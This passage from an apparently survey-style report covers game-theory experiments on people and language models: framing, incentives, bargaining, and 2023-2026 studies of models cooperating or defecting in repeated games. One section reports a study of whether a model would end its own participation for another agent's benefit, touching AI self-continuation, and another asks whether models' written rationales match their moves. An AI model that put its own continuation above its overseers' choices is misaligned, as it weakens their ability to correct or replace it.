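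More recent experiments suggest that the second effect is often small. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) told people which result they expected in a range of standard economic games and tasks. A mild hint moved the average response by about 0.13 standard deviations. Telling people that they would be doing the experimenters a favour by choosing more, or less, moved it by about 0.6. In survey experiments, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) found that revealing the hypothesis made little difference to people's answers. Experimenters ordinarily give much weaker clues, so a wish to please is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between Deutsch's groups, whose players had explicit instructions to follow.

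### Changing only the name

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested a much smaller change. They had pairs of Stanford students play a seven-round prisoner's dilemma with the same rules and payoffs, but called it the "Wall Street Game" for some pairs and the "Community Game" for others. In the first round, about a third of the players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game.

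Before the experiment, advisers in the students' halls of residence had picked out students they thought especially likely to cooperate or to defect. Those expected to cooperate were no more cooperative than the others, while the game's name made a large difference to both groups. The researchers found a similar effect of the name among trainee pilots in Israel. The samples were small, though, and the result doesn't show whether the name made players care more about each other or only made them expect the other to cooperate.

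Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues (2012) separated these explanations. They too found more cooperation when they called a prisoner's dilemma the "Community Game" than when they called it the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other, and also when only one of the two controlled their own move. If the word "community" made people more generous, it should have increased cooperation in those versions as well. Anna Dreber, Ellingsen and others (2013) then found that social labels had no effect in games where one person divides money with another, who has no choice to make.

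These results limit the original finding, but they also bring it close to Schelling's. Someone who cares only about money will defect under either name. But many people are willing to cooperate if they think the other player will, and the name helps them predict this because they know the other player has read it too. It works like a sign Schelling imagined in a department store, directing people who have lost each other to meet at the information booth. The sign doesn't make anyone more eager to find their companion, and it helps only if each expects the other to follow it. A few words in a prompt could in principle do the same for two language models, provided that each receives them and assumes the other has too.

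## From 1960: when a departure counts against the theory

By 1960, defenders of game theory could explain results that departed from its predictions in many ways. The players might have cared about fairness, misread the instructions, tried to beat each other or guessed wrongly about what the others would do. Over the following decades, economists tried to rule out these explanations by controlling what players earned, what they knew about each other and whom they faced.

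### One buyer and one seller

Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker had people bargain in pairs, one as the only seller of a good and the other as its only buyer. They had to agree on a quantity, which determined their total profit, and a price, which divided that profit between them. Each had a table showing their own profit from every possible deal. At the Pareto optimal quantity, neither could earn more without the other earning less.

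As Roth recounts, Siegel and Fouraker ran the game with three levels of information: both bargainers saw only their own tables, one saw both tables, or both did. The more the bargainers knew, the more often they chose the Pareto optimal quantity and a price that gave them equal profits. One would expect the first effect from people who want money and can now see how to earn it. The second is harder to attribute to self-interest. A bargainer who sees both tables learns what would be fair as well as what would be profitable, so information that clarifies the intended game may also change what the player wants from it. Siegel and Fouraker kept all their bargainers anonymous, so their results don't show how much difference anonymity made.

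Siegel and Fouraker also looked at how much the bargainers lost by missing the best quantity. In their first tables, a near miss cost very little. Suppose a pair could make $10.00 at the best quantity and $9.90 at the next one. If they split the profit evenly, correcting the error is worth only five cents to each, so they have little reason to reopen the deal. Siegel and Fouraker reasoned that if this was why quantities varied, larger differences in profit between neighbouring quantities should produce more agreements on the best one. They tested this with new tables that had larger differences. The quantities could have varied as much as before, which would have counted against the explanation, but they varied much less.

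*Management Science* later published a critique, *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making*, which argues that artifacts in the results severely limit what anyone can infer from them. It challenges the claim that bargainers tend towards the best quantity even when they know only their own profits. According to the critique, that prediction makes sense only if both bargainers know both profit tables.

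The rules of bargaining also mattered. *An Experimental Disposition of Alternative Bilateral Monopoly Models* reports a version with price leadership, in which one side has the advantage of naming a price and the other chooses how much to trade at that price. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium leaves both sides with less than they could have had, and the results generally supported the equilibrium prediction. Bargainers of equal strength had instead tended towards the Pareto optimal quantity.

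### The case for paying people

Siegel and Fouraker paid their bargainers according to the deals they made. The argument for doing so goes back to a dispute over a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked people to choose between imaginary bundles, such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes or six hats and nine pairs. From one person's choices between hats and shoes and between hats and coats, he worked out a curve that fitted her choices between shoes and coats fairly closely.

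In 1942 W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman objected to the experiment despite its good fit. They argued that people in such an artificial situation cannot know what they would really choose, and so will, in good faith, make their answers systematic. The results would then be "plausible but spurious". They wanted "actual reactions to actual stimuli". Economists now mostly use this objection to explain why an experiment contradicts a theory, but Wallis and Friedman used it against an experiment that agreed with one.

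Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart responded in 1951 by offering people breakfasts of bacon and eggs, on condition that they ate everything they chose. That made the choice real, but a person can eat only so much in a sitting. Each person therefore made a single choice, repeated a month later, and Rousseas and Hart had to combine the choices of different people with similar tastes to find a pattern. Money avoids this problem, and by the end of the 1950s many economists were paying subjects according to their choices.

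Hypothetical questions have still proved to have some value. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many took the certain sum. Yet many of the same people preferred a 10 per cent chance of 500 million to an 11 per cent chance of 100 million. No one who maximises average utility can make both choices, because the second pair of options is the first with an 89 per cent chance of 100 million removed from each option. Roth notes that experimenters have since found the same pattern with real, much smaller sums. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments on financial incentives in 1999 and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged but usually reduced the variation, much as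 Siegel and Fouraker's new tables had.

### Smith's conditions

Paying people gives them the preferences the experimenter wants only under certain conditions, which Vernon Smith set out in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982). Players must always prefer more of the reward to less. The reward must depend on their choices in a way they understand, so a flat fee for turning up does not count. It must also be large enough to outweigh everything else they might care about in the experiment, such as effort, boredom or a wish to come first. Players should know only their own payoffs, because someone who can't see what the others earn can't envy them or try to help them. Smith added a fifth condition for applying the results elsewhere, which is that what holds in the laboratory must also hold outside it in similar circumstances. Anyone testing a language model has to meet the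 first three conditions without money.

The fourth condition, privacy, is the most contentious, since much of game theory assumes that players know each other's payoffs. Traders in markets do not seem to need this knowledge to reach equilibrium. Smith compared markets where traders knew only their own values and costs with markets where they knew everyone's, and found that the extra information slowed the approach to the competitive equilibrium. But he points out that in a two-person game, players who can't see each other's payoffs cannot identify a cooperative outcome and deliberately aim for it. Privacy therefore makes equilibrium play more likely partly by preventing deliberate cooperation.

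Later bargaining experiments showed how much depends on this knowledge. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, describes a way to control for attitudes to risk, which cash payments leave uncontrolled. Players divide lottery tickets instead of money, and each player's share is their chance of winning a fixed prize. Because a player can only win or not win, the chance of winning can serve as the player's utility. Theories such as Nash's then predict an equal division of the tickets, whatever the prizes are and whoever knows about them.

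Roth and Keith Murnighan tested this in 1982 with pairs in which one player could win $20 and the other $5. When the $5 player did not know the other's prize, agreements clustered around an equal division of the tickets, worth an average of $10 to the $20 player and $2.50 to the $5 player. When the $5 player did know, a second cluster appeared at 20 per cent of the tickets for the $20 player and 80 per cent for the $5 player, worth an average of $4 to each. Whether the $20 player knew the other's prize made no comparable difference.

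The $5 players who pressed for more tickets also failed to reach agreement more often. Disagreement was highest, at 33 per cent, when the $5 player knew both prizes but the $20 player did not, and the $5 player could not know whether the $20 player did. A $20 player who doubted the $5 player's story might then have been sincere or bluffing. The extra disagreements cancelled out the better terms, so $5 players earned about the same on average whether or not they knew both prizes. They departed from the theory's prediction, but no other behaviour Roth and Murnighan observed would have earned them more.

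### Binmore's conditions

In *Why Experiment in Economics?* (1999), Ken Binmore argued that we should expect theory to work in the laboratory only if the problem is reasonably simple and looks simple to the players, the incentives are adequate, and the players have enough time to adjust by trial and error. He has compared ignoring these conditions to doing chemistry with dirty test tubes.

The third condition reflects the view Milnor quoted, that people typically reach an equilibrium this way and not by reasoning. If Binmore is right, the first few rounds of an experiment show only where the process starts. This also means he is defending a different claim from the one Flood and Dresher set out to test.

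Because "simple", "adequate" and "enough" have no numerical thresholds, a defender of the theory can always respond to a failed prediction by asking for a simpler game, more practice or higher stakes. Yet an experimenter who finds equilibrium play in the first round does not discard the result because the players had no practice. If these conditions are used only to excuse failures, they protect the theory from evidence without making it more accurate.

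Even if someone supplied the numbers, the conditions would exclude many of the situations in which people want to use game theory. Most people sell few houses and go through few divorces, and they can't practise against different opponents first. RAND's game theorists were advising on wars too destructive to fight even once. A theory that describes only well-practised players in simple games gives little guidance about what an opponent will do in a crisis.

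Binmore accepts the second point, which is a large concession. He says we should not expect the theory to predict behavior where his conditions fail, whether in the laboratory or in the field. The first point can be answered only if experimenters fix the stakes and the number of rounds before they see the results. His conditions then imply a testable prediction that departures from the theory should shrink as stakes and experience increase.

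Sometimes they do, as when practice moved players towards equilibrium in the ten-round prisoner's dilemmas described earlier. But higher stakes have done much less in the ultimatum game, which is Weibull's bargaining game with the first player free to offer any share. Lisa Cameron ran it in Indonesia in the 1990s with stakes of up to about three times participants' monthly spending. The second players became somewhat more willing to accept a given share, but the first players did not start offering less. It is hard to call those incentives inadequate, so the problem seems more likely to be the assumption that players care only about their own money, or that they expect others to.

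### Two versions of the same game

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested the excuses without settling what counts as adequate. They had people play a series of games once each, in two versions. Most people did what the theory predicts in one version of each game, but the theory failed badly in the other, where Goeree and Holt had changed the payoffs.

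One of the games was the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents, without communicating. Both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the player who claimed more also pays a penalty to the one who claimed less. With a penalty of 5 cents, players who both claim 300 get 300 each, but either could have claimed 299 and received 304. The other would then do better to claim 298, and so on down. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether the penalty is 5 cents or 180 cents.

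About 80 per cent of players claimed 180 when the penalty was large, but when it was small, about 80 per cent claimed 300, the claim furthest from equilibrium.

It helps to see what a player earns, in cents, from each of the two extreme claims:

| Penalty and own claim | Other claims 180 | Other claims 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, claim 180 | 180 | 185 |
| 5 cents, claim 300 | 175 | 300 |
| 180 cents, claim 180 | 180 | 360 |
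| 180 cents, claim 300 | 0 | 300 |

With the large penalty, the low claim is better than the high one in both columns. With the small penalty, claiming 300 instead of 180 loses 5 cents if the other player claims 180 and gains 115 cents if the other player claims 300. Of these two claims, 300 is therefore better for anyone who thinks the other player has more than about a 4 per cent chance of claiming 300. If 80 per cent of players claim 300 and the rest claim 180, claiming 300 earns 275 cents on average and claiming 180 earns 184.

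Binmore's conditions don't explain the difference very well. The two versions have the same rules and are equally simple, and players had no practice at either. If lack of practice excuses the theory's failure with the small penalty, it also disqualifies its success with the large one. Incentives do differ between the versions, but an equilibrium depends only on whether a player can gain by changing strategy, not on how much. Anyone who says that a 5-cent penalty is inadequate is admitting that the theory leaves out something that affects what people do.

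Practice does not make the prediction reliable either. Monica Capra, Goeree, Holt and Rosario Gomez had published a repeated version in 1999, with claims between 80 and 200 cents and a new opponent each round. With the largest penalties, claims fell close to the equilibrium of 80 cents over ten rounds. With the smallest, they stayed near the top of the range. Trial and error led these players away from the equilibrium because high claims paid well as long as others also made them.

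An experiment by Randolph Beard and Richard Beil helps to locate the fault. Crawford's lecture notes, *Economics 207, Experimental Economics* (2002), give the figures. The first player could take $9.75 and end the game, or pass. If the first player passed, the second could take $5, which gave the first player $10, or take $4.75, which gave the first player $3. A second player who wants more money takes the $5, so a first player who expects this should pass and collect $10. Yet 23 of 35 first players took the $9.75.

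Across all of Beard and Beil's versions, only two of the 91 second players who got to move gave up money. Both were in the version just described, where the 12 first players who passed averaged $8.83. They would have earned more by playing safe, so the caution of those who did looks sensible in hindsight. Caution looks less sensible in the next version, where the safe amount was $9.00. There, 20 of 31 first players still took it, although all 11 second players who got to move chose the $5. When Beard and Beil cut the safe amount to $7.00, only 5 of 25 first players took it.

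Almost all the second players did what the theory predicts, but the first players did not trust them to. The weak point seems to be the fourth assumption, about beliefs. Preferences may also play a part, because some first players may have liked being in control, and Crawford mentions survey evidence for this. But people who had already played second were significantly more willing to pass, which suggests that many had underestimated how reliably others would take the money. Crawford points to a theory by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey that allows for such doubts. It assumes that people make mistakes, though less often when a mistake would lose them more, and that they expect the same of others. Unlike the standard equilibrium, it predicts that the size of the safe amount will matter.

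### Playing a robot whose strategy is known

An experimenter can replace the other players to try to avoid the problems caused by beliefs about them. Roth and Murnighan did this in 1978 with a prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length. They told players that the opponent was programmed, but not what strategy it used. In a 1983 follow-up, they told players that they would face a different person in each session, but everyone was actually playing the experimenter. In both studies, players still had to guess what the opponent would do.

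In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) made sure that players did not have to guess how their opponent would play. They told 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, that their opponent was a computer program using Nash's trigger strategy of never cooperating again after a defection. The students had to pass a quiz on the payoffs, the program and the chance of another round. During play, the screen showed the program's next move before they chose their own.

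Mutual cooperation earned the student 75 points a round, mutual defection 30, and defecting while the program cooperated 120. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating throughout earns an expected 75/(1 − δ), and defecting throughout earns 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). These are equal when δ is one half, so a student should cooperate in every round if δ is higher and defect in every round if it is lower. Switching partway through is never best, because a round of cooperation leaves the student in the same position as at the start, and after a defection the program will never cooperate again. *Tit for tat*, which copies the opponent's last move, would have made a poorer test, because cooperating after a defection can then be a sensible way to restore mutual cooperation.

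Each student played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. In the first round, 9.5 per cent cooperated when δ was 0.1 and 76 per cent when it was 0.7. Cooperation rose much more steeply with δ than researchers have found when people play each other. But only 65 per cent of all choices were the best available, and only two of the 100 students made the best choice every time. Sixteen earned less than they would have by making the same move in all 24 games.

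The students made different kinds of mistakes. Just over half cooperated at least once after they had defected, when cooperating could gain them nothing, and about a quarter did so in three or more games. Others started by cooperating and then defected, apparently hoping to catch the last round, which Duffy and colleagues call sniping. Students who scored well on a test of reasoning were less likely to cooperate after defecting and more likely to snipe. A player who knew when each game would end could have made 4,680 points by sniping, compared with 4,050 from the best strategy for a player who didn't know.

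This design almost eliminates the need for the fourth of the five assumptions behind an equilibrium prediction. Students don't need to guess the program's goals or how it chooses its moves, because they can read its next move on the screen. The design also removes much of the risk that the first assumption fails, since few people will sacrifice money to be kind or fair to a program.

The remaining question about the first assumption is whether the students cared enough about the points. When δ was 0.4, defecting throughout earned only 15 points more on average than cooperating throughout. A point was worth a cent, and each game had a one-in-four chance of counting towards a student's pay, so choosing the wrong strategy cost less than four cents on average. Siegel and Fouraker would have wanted a bigger difference. Some students may also have cooperated after defecting just to see whether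 the program did as promised.

The quiz checks the second assumption, that players understand the rules, but the third is still in doubt. Snipers seem to have played as though they could anticipate the end of the game, although the chance of another round never changed. Among students with low reasoning scores, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, as if applying a habit from ordinary life to a game where only δ should have mattered. The fifth assumption, that players reason correctly, is fully open to doubt, and it is hard to reconcile with players cooperating with a program that has already stopped cooperating for good.

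The drawback of this clarity is that the students were no longer playing a game in the full sense. They faced a decision with one right answer, so their mistakes can't count against the prediction that two people will reach an equilibrium together. When a player in an ordinary repeated game stops cooperating, an experimenter may conclude that the player expected betrayal or had lost patience with the other side. The students' mistakes make that inference riskier, because some of them stopped cooperating even though the screen already showed that the program would cooperate next.

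## 2023 to 2026: how language models depart from equilibrium, and the competing explanations

Researchers first tried these games on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, using one-shot games such as the ultimatum game. Its choices changed easily with the prompt. In May 2023, the preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* moved on to repeated games, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 playing each other. It argued that such models would soon be interacting with people and with each other all the time. Game experiments are suited to studying these interactions because they require only a record of choices, not an understanding of how the model works internally.

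Many of the models cooperated where the theory predicts defection. There are five main explanations:

- Sound reasoning about a repeated game. The model cooperates because it expects the other player to reciprocate or retaliate, as Nash expected of Alchian and Williams.
- A cooperative disposition from training. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and considerate, so a model may act as if it values the other player's payoff, or cooperation itself.
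- Imitation of human data. The text that models learn from includes accounts of these same experiments, and a model may choose what people usually choose.
- A misread task. The model may, for instance, take penalties for rewards.
- Faulty reasoning. The model understands the game and aims for points, but picks a move that doesn't serve that aim.

An experimenter can try to separate them by changing the game. Roughly, this is what a cooperating model should do under three of the explanations:

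| | Known last round | New opponent each round | Game likely to end soon | All payoffs ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Defects in it, if not before | Defects | Defects | No change |
| Cooperative disposition | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | No change |
| Imitation of people | Usually defects | Cooperates less | Cooperates less | Little change |

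A misreading or a mistake could produce almost any pattern, so those explanations need checks of their own.

### One defection and no forgiveness

In the final version of the 2023 preprint, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 play ten-round games. In the prompt, the researchers called the moves Option J and Option F, listed the points for each outcome and said there would be ten rounds with the same player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got nothing.

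GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with another copy of itself, so each copy scored 80 points instead of the equilibrium score of 50. It also cooperated throughout with a program that always cooperated, although it could have scored 100 points by defecting. But when a program defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. This matches Nash's trigger strategy, except that Nash expected players to defect at the end. In further tests, GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

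The researchers describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish". Refusing to forgive earned it 90 points, while forgiving would have earned 72. But GPT-4 also cooperated in round ten with a program that had cooperated nine times in a row, which a selfish player who understood the game would not have done.

The most informative test varied what GPT-4 was told about its opponent, so it bears on the fourth assumption behind an equilibrium prediction, which concerns beliefs. The researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which is the best response. Duffy and colleagues had similarly removed the need for their students to guess how the opponent would play. The result counts against two explanations, that GPT-4 has a general preference for cooperating and that it could not read the payoffs. Sound reasoning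 doesn't fit either, because GPT-4 cooperated in the last round when it lacked this information. A remembered rule, such as cooperating until the other player defects, would explain most of GPT-4's play when it had not been told what to expect.

The lack of forgiveness persisted despite changes to the order and names of the options, the unit of payment and the cover story, but it disappeared when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

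A second game, the Battle of the Sexes, revealed a more specific fault. In this game, the players earn points only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one. GPT-4 earned 10 points when both players chose its preferred option and 7 when both chose the other. Its opponent alternated between the two. GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so it matched its opponent in half the rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the alternation.

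GPT-4 had noticed the pattern. When the researchers also asked it to predict the opponent's next move, it was right from round five onwards. When they had it make that prediction before choosing its own move, it started to alternate. Its beliefs were good enough, but it had failed to act on them, which is a failure of the fifth assumption. GPT-4 dates from 2023, however, and many later models work through a problem before they answer, much as this prompt made GPT-4 do.

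### A new opponent every round

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared fixed with changing opponents, the comparison Nash had asked for in 1950. It varies the third assumption, about which game the players take themselves to be in, because only a fixed pair has a relationship to protect. They ran five small open models for 100 rounds in each condition and compared them with people from an experiment published in 2022. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points each and mutual defection 1, and a lone defector got 4 while the other player got nothing. These were some of the rates of cooperation:

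| | Fixed opponent | Changing opponents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B, like Phi, cooperated more when opponents changed.

People cooperated half as often with changing opponents, as both sound reasoning and Nash's comments would suggest, but the models did not follow this pattern. With these payoffs, defecting adds one point to a player's score in every round, whatever the other player does. Qwen's opponent in the changing condition cooperated every time and had no memory, so it could not have retaliated. Qwen scored 300 points and could have scored 400 by defecting. Neither sound reasoning nor imitation of people's choices explains this well, but a fixed habit of cooperating does.

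However, Gao and Raffo told each model in the prompt that it was "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", and a few lines later told it to choose only to maximise its total points. They wanted to know whether models could stand in for human subjects, and the role makes sense for that purpose. Their results do show that these models, when asked to play a person of limited ability, didn't play as the human subjects had.

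They also suggest that several models have strong default tendencies to cooperate, but the experiment can't support that because every model played the role. A model that cooperated may have been acting out its idea of an ordinary person. The lost points aren't evidence of faulty reasoning either, because the prompt asked for a player who reasons badly. Running the same games without the sentence that assigns the role would show how much the role mattered.

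The prompt in the fixed condition mentions "many rounds" without giving a number, so the models have no known last round from which to reason backwards. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another round is at least one in three. Qwen and Gemma's cooperation with a fixed opponent may therefore not have been a departure from equilibrium.

The two conditions differed in memory as well as pairing, since only the changing opponent had no memory. Each model also played each condition only once, so Phi's jump from 28 to 50 per cent could be due to chance.

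There is better evidence that models can imitate people when researchers set them up to do so. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that calibrated models reproduced people's average behaviour without being told to play a particular kind of person. But calibration means choosing a set-up in which the model matches the human data, so this result doesn't show that imitation explains a model's cooperation in other set-ups.

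### The same game with larger numbers

Multiplying every payoff by ten produces an equivalent game, like the disguised ones in RAND's 1952 bargaining experiments. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played the game with prompts in English or Vietnamese.

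GPT-4o defected more as the stated payoffs shrank. Mistral Large did the opposite, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Huynh and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of stakes, which would make it a test of the first assumption, that players want the stated payoffs. But larger payoffs raise the stakes only if the model treats ten points as worth more than one.

Neither sound reasoning nor a fixed disposition to cooperate can explain a change in play when only the scale has changed. The remaining explanations are misreadings and mistakes, which are hard to tell apart here because the paper is inconsistent about what the numbers meant. They are payoffs in the description of the method, where 10 is the best result, but penalties in the results. The paper also calls Option A defection, and A is the dominant strategy only if players want low numbers. A selfish model that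 took the numbers for rewards would have chosen Option B, and the researchers would have counted that as cooperation.

The printed matrix for the smallest payoffs adds to the doubt. Two of its entries are swapped, which would make cooperation the best move for every player. This is probably a misprint, but the smallest payoffs also produced the most unusual play. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku misjudged the size of these payoffs in Vietnamese and tried to maximise its penalties.

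They also gave each agent a "cooperative" or a "selfish" personality, much as Deutsch gave his players different aims, and then averaged the round-by-round results across personalities. Such instructions can strongly affect how a model plays. In a three-player game in the same study, GPT-4o never cooperated when the prompt told it to be selfish. The averages therefore reflect both the models' own tendencies and the researchers' instructions.

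### A game that may end at any time

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that the game would end after each round, and the prompt stated that chance. This changes the intended game itself, so a player who satisfies all five assumptions should respond to it. Their payoffs were the ones in the first table of this report. Steady cooperation is then an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least a half, which was true in two of these three conditions:

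| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The prompt told both models to maximise their total score. Gemini played as sound reasoning predicts, with its cooperation collapsing on the right side of the threshold. Imitating people would also reduce cooperation in a short game, but probably not to almost none. GPT-4o mini became slightly more cooperative when cooperation no longer made sense, which looks like a habit or disposition.

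The models did not meet the same opponents in each condition, so the comparison in the table is inexact. They played in tournaments of 24 agents, alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat, and after each of five phases the more successful agents increased in number and the others decreased. GPT-4o mini died out before the third phase of the 75 per cent tournament, so its 96 per cent comes from only 194 decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once. Even so, the gap between 2 and 96 per cent is too large for these details to explain.

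A model can respond to the length of a game without working backwards from the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games with a stated chance of continuing with games of a known length. An open model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain, but did not defect in the last round when the length was known. Smaller models played the same way in both. The larger model seems to have identified the kind of game and retrieved a suitable way to play, which combines reasoning and imitation, two explanations that are usually treated separately.

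### Whether stated reasons explain the moves

A language model can write down its reasons before every move, whereas Flood could get reasons from only a few subjects. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 such rationales. They argue that the rationales are the decision process itself, because the model writes each rationale first and the move follows from it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's most interesting example is a mistake Gemini made in the tournament where each game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. Gemini once wrote that it expected four rounds, and it cooperated because that seemed long enough to build trust. The true average is one and a third rounds; four is the average when the chance of ending is 25 per cent. Gemini almost always defected in this tournament, so they conclude that the error led it to cooperate.

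That may well be right, but this is the only case in their coded sample from that tournament in which Gemini mentioned the length of the game and still cooperated. A model already inclined to cooperate could also have produced a sum that justified cooperating. One could test this by correcting the number in the rationale, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether the move changes.

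GPT-4o mini's rationales suggest the opposite. In one, it noted the 75 per cent chance that the game would end, then chose to cooperate to build trust in later rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the last step almost a non sequitur. If a model mentions the decisive fact and then ignores it, the rationale is at best an incomplete explanation of its move.

Gemini mentioned the length of the game more often than GPT-4o mini and also adapted to it better, but the statistics don't show that one caused the other. A third factor, such as a difference in training, could produce both. Two language models coded the rationales, and they disagreed on about one in seven.

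The evidence is stronger that writing out reasons affects play, whether or not those reasons are accurate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger open models kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer immediately. When Llama 70B reasoned step by step, it played almost exactly the equilibrium. The model and payoffs were the same both times, so its cooperation when answering directly can't have come from careful thought about the game.

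In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason tended to contribute nothing to a shared fund, and OpenAI's o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. This statement is easy to believe because it fits both the incentives and the move, but for the same reason it adds little to them. Stated reasons are most useful when they predict something the moves have not already shown, as GPT-4's forecasts in the Battle of the Sexes did.

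### Newer models and the last round

The models in the four studies above were either small or are now old, and their mistakes are mainly of historical interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether newer models still misread such games. It used a 20-round prisoner's dilemma and a harmony game, in which cooperating is the dominant strategy and is also best for both players, so a player who understands the game has no reason to defect.

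Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in only about 60 per cent of rounds in the harmony game. Their successors Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time. The newer models were telling games apart rather than always cooperating, since they cooperated only 18 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when the opponent's strategy was exploitative. An inability to analyse a game with two players and two moves is now unlikely to explain anything a leading model does.

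The last round is then the most useful to examine, because players need no backward induction to choose their move. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that they would play ten rounds. In prisoner's dilemmas and similar games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round, more than half the time through round nine, and never in round ten. This is how a selfish player behaves in the reputation theory of Kreps and his colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last, when people, according to Affonso, typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

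Opus's 57 per cent is probably another misleading average. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93 per cent of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. If it kept to those rates in the last round, 57 per cent means only that about six in ten opponents had cooperated in round nine. The results of de Melo and colleagues fit this reading. In their last round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with opponents who had played generously, and GPT-5.2 always defected against them.

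Affonso takes Opus's play as a sign that its training made cooperation valuable for its own sake, but allows that Opus may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. The second explanation is weak for the last round, for the reason already given. The differences between companies also favour training over imitation as an explanation. Four of Anthropic's larger models cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time overall. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8 per cent to 57. Companies train their models on much of the same human writing, which makes it unlikely that this writing alone produced such different play.

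However, these dispositions are not fixed. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in Affonso's last round, but de Melo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with a generous opponent whom the prompt had described as cooperative. The two studies used different prompts, opponents and numbers of rounds. Affonso also ran the largest models only once against each programmed opponent in each game.

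By October 2026 researchers had tested newer models with less familiar games. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) offered GPT-5.6 Sol the option of ending its own participation to give another agent 10,000 extra credits. A purely selfish player would refuse. In most conditions GPT-5.6 Sol accepted some of the time, and it usually accepted when the prompt presented the other agent as its own continuation or as a different model with similar capabilities. The researchers conclude that it has a mixture of selfless and instrumental motives. If so, the first assumption fails, and the model may be playing an equilibrium of a different game from the one the experimenter wrote down.

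But concern for others can't explain every departure. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), copies of a model could each contribute points to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. If nobody contributed, each player lost all 40 of their points with probability p. If the group reached its target, each kept 20. When p is 0.2, players keep 32 points on average if nobody contributes, so contributing makes every player worse off, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

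Yet whenever p was below a half, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B did worse than this equilibrium in every game, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse in 80 per cent of games. Since both a selfish player and a generous one would have kept their money, these models either miscalculated the risk or contributed out of habit. Several are the smaller and cheaper models in their families, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

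## 2024 to 2026: prompts as instructions in language-model games

People in a game experiment learn about the game from the instructions, the room, the experimenter's manner and what they can see of the other players, but a language model has only the prompt and what it learned in training. In a few paragraphs, the prompt has to state the rules, name the actions, set a goal, give the model a role and supply the history of earlier rounds.

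These parts of a prompt affect different assumptions behind an equilibrium prediction. The goal and the role affect the model's objective, and the rules affect whether it understands the game. The action names and the story affect which game it thinks it is playing, while the history and any description of the opponent affect its beliefs. A single word can affect several of these at once. "Friend", for example, describes the opponent and also suggests how the model should treat them.

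### Chief executives and friends

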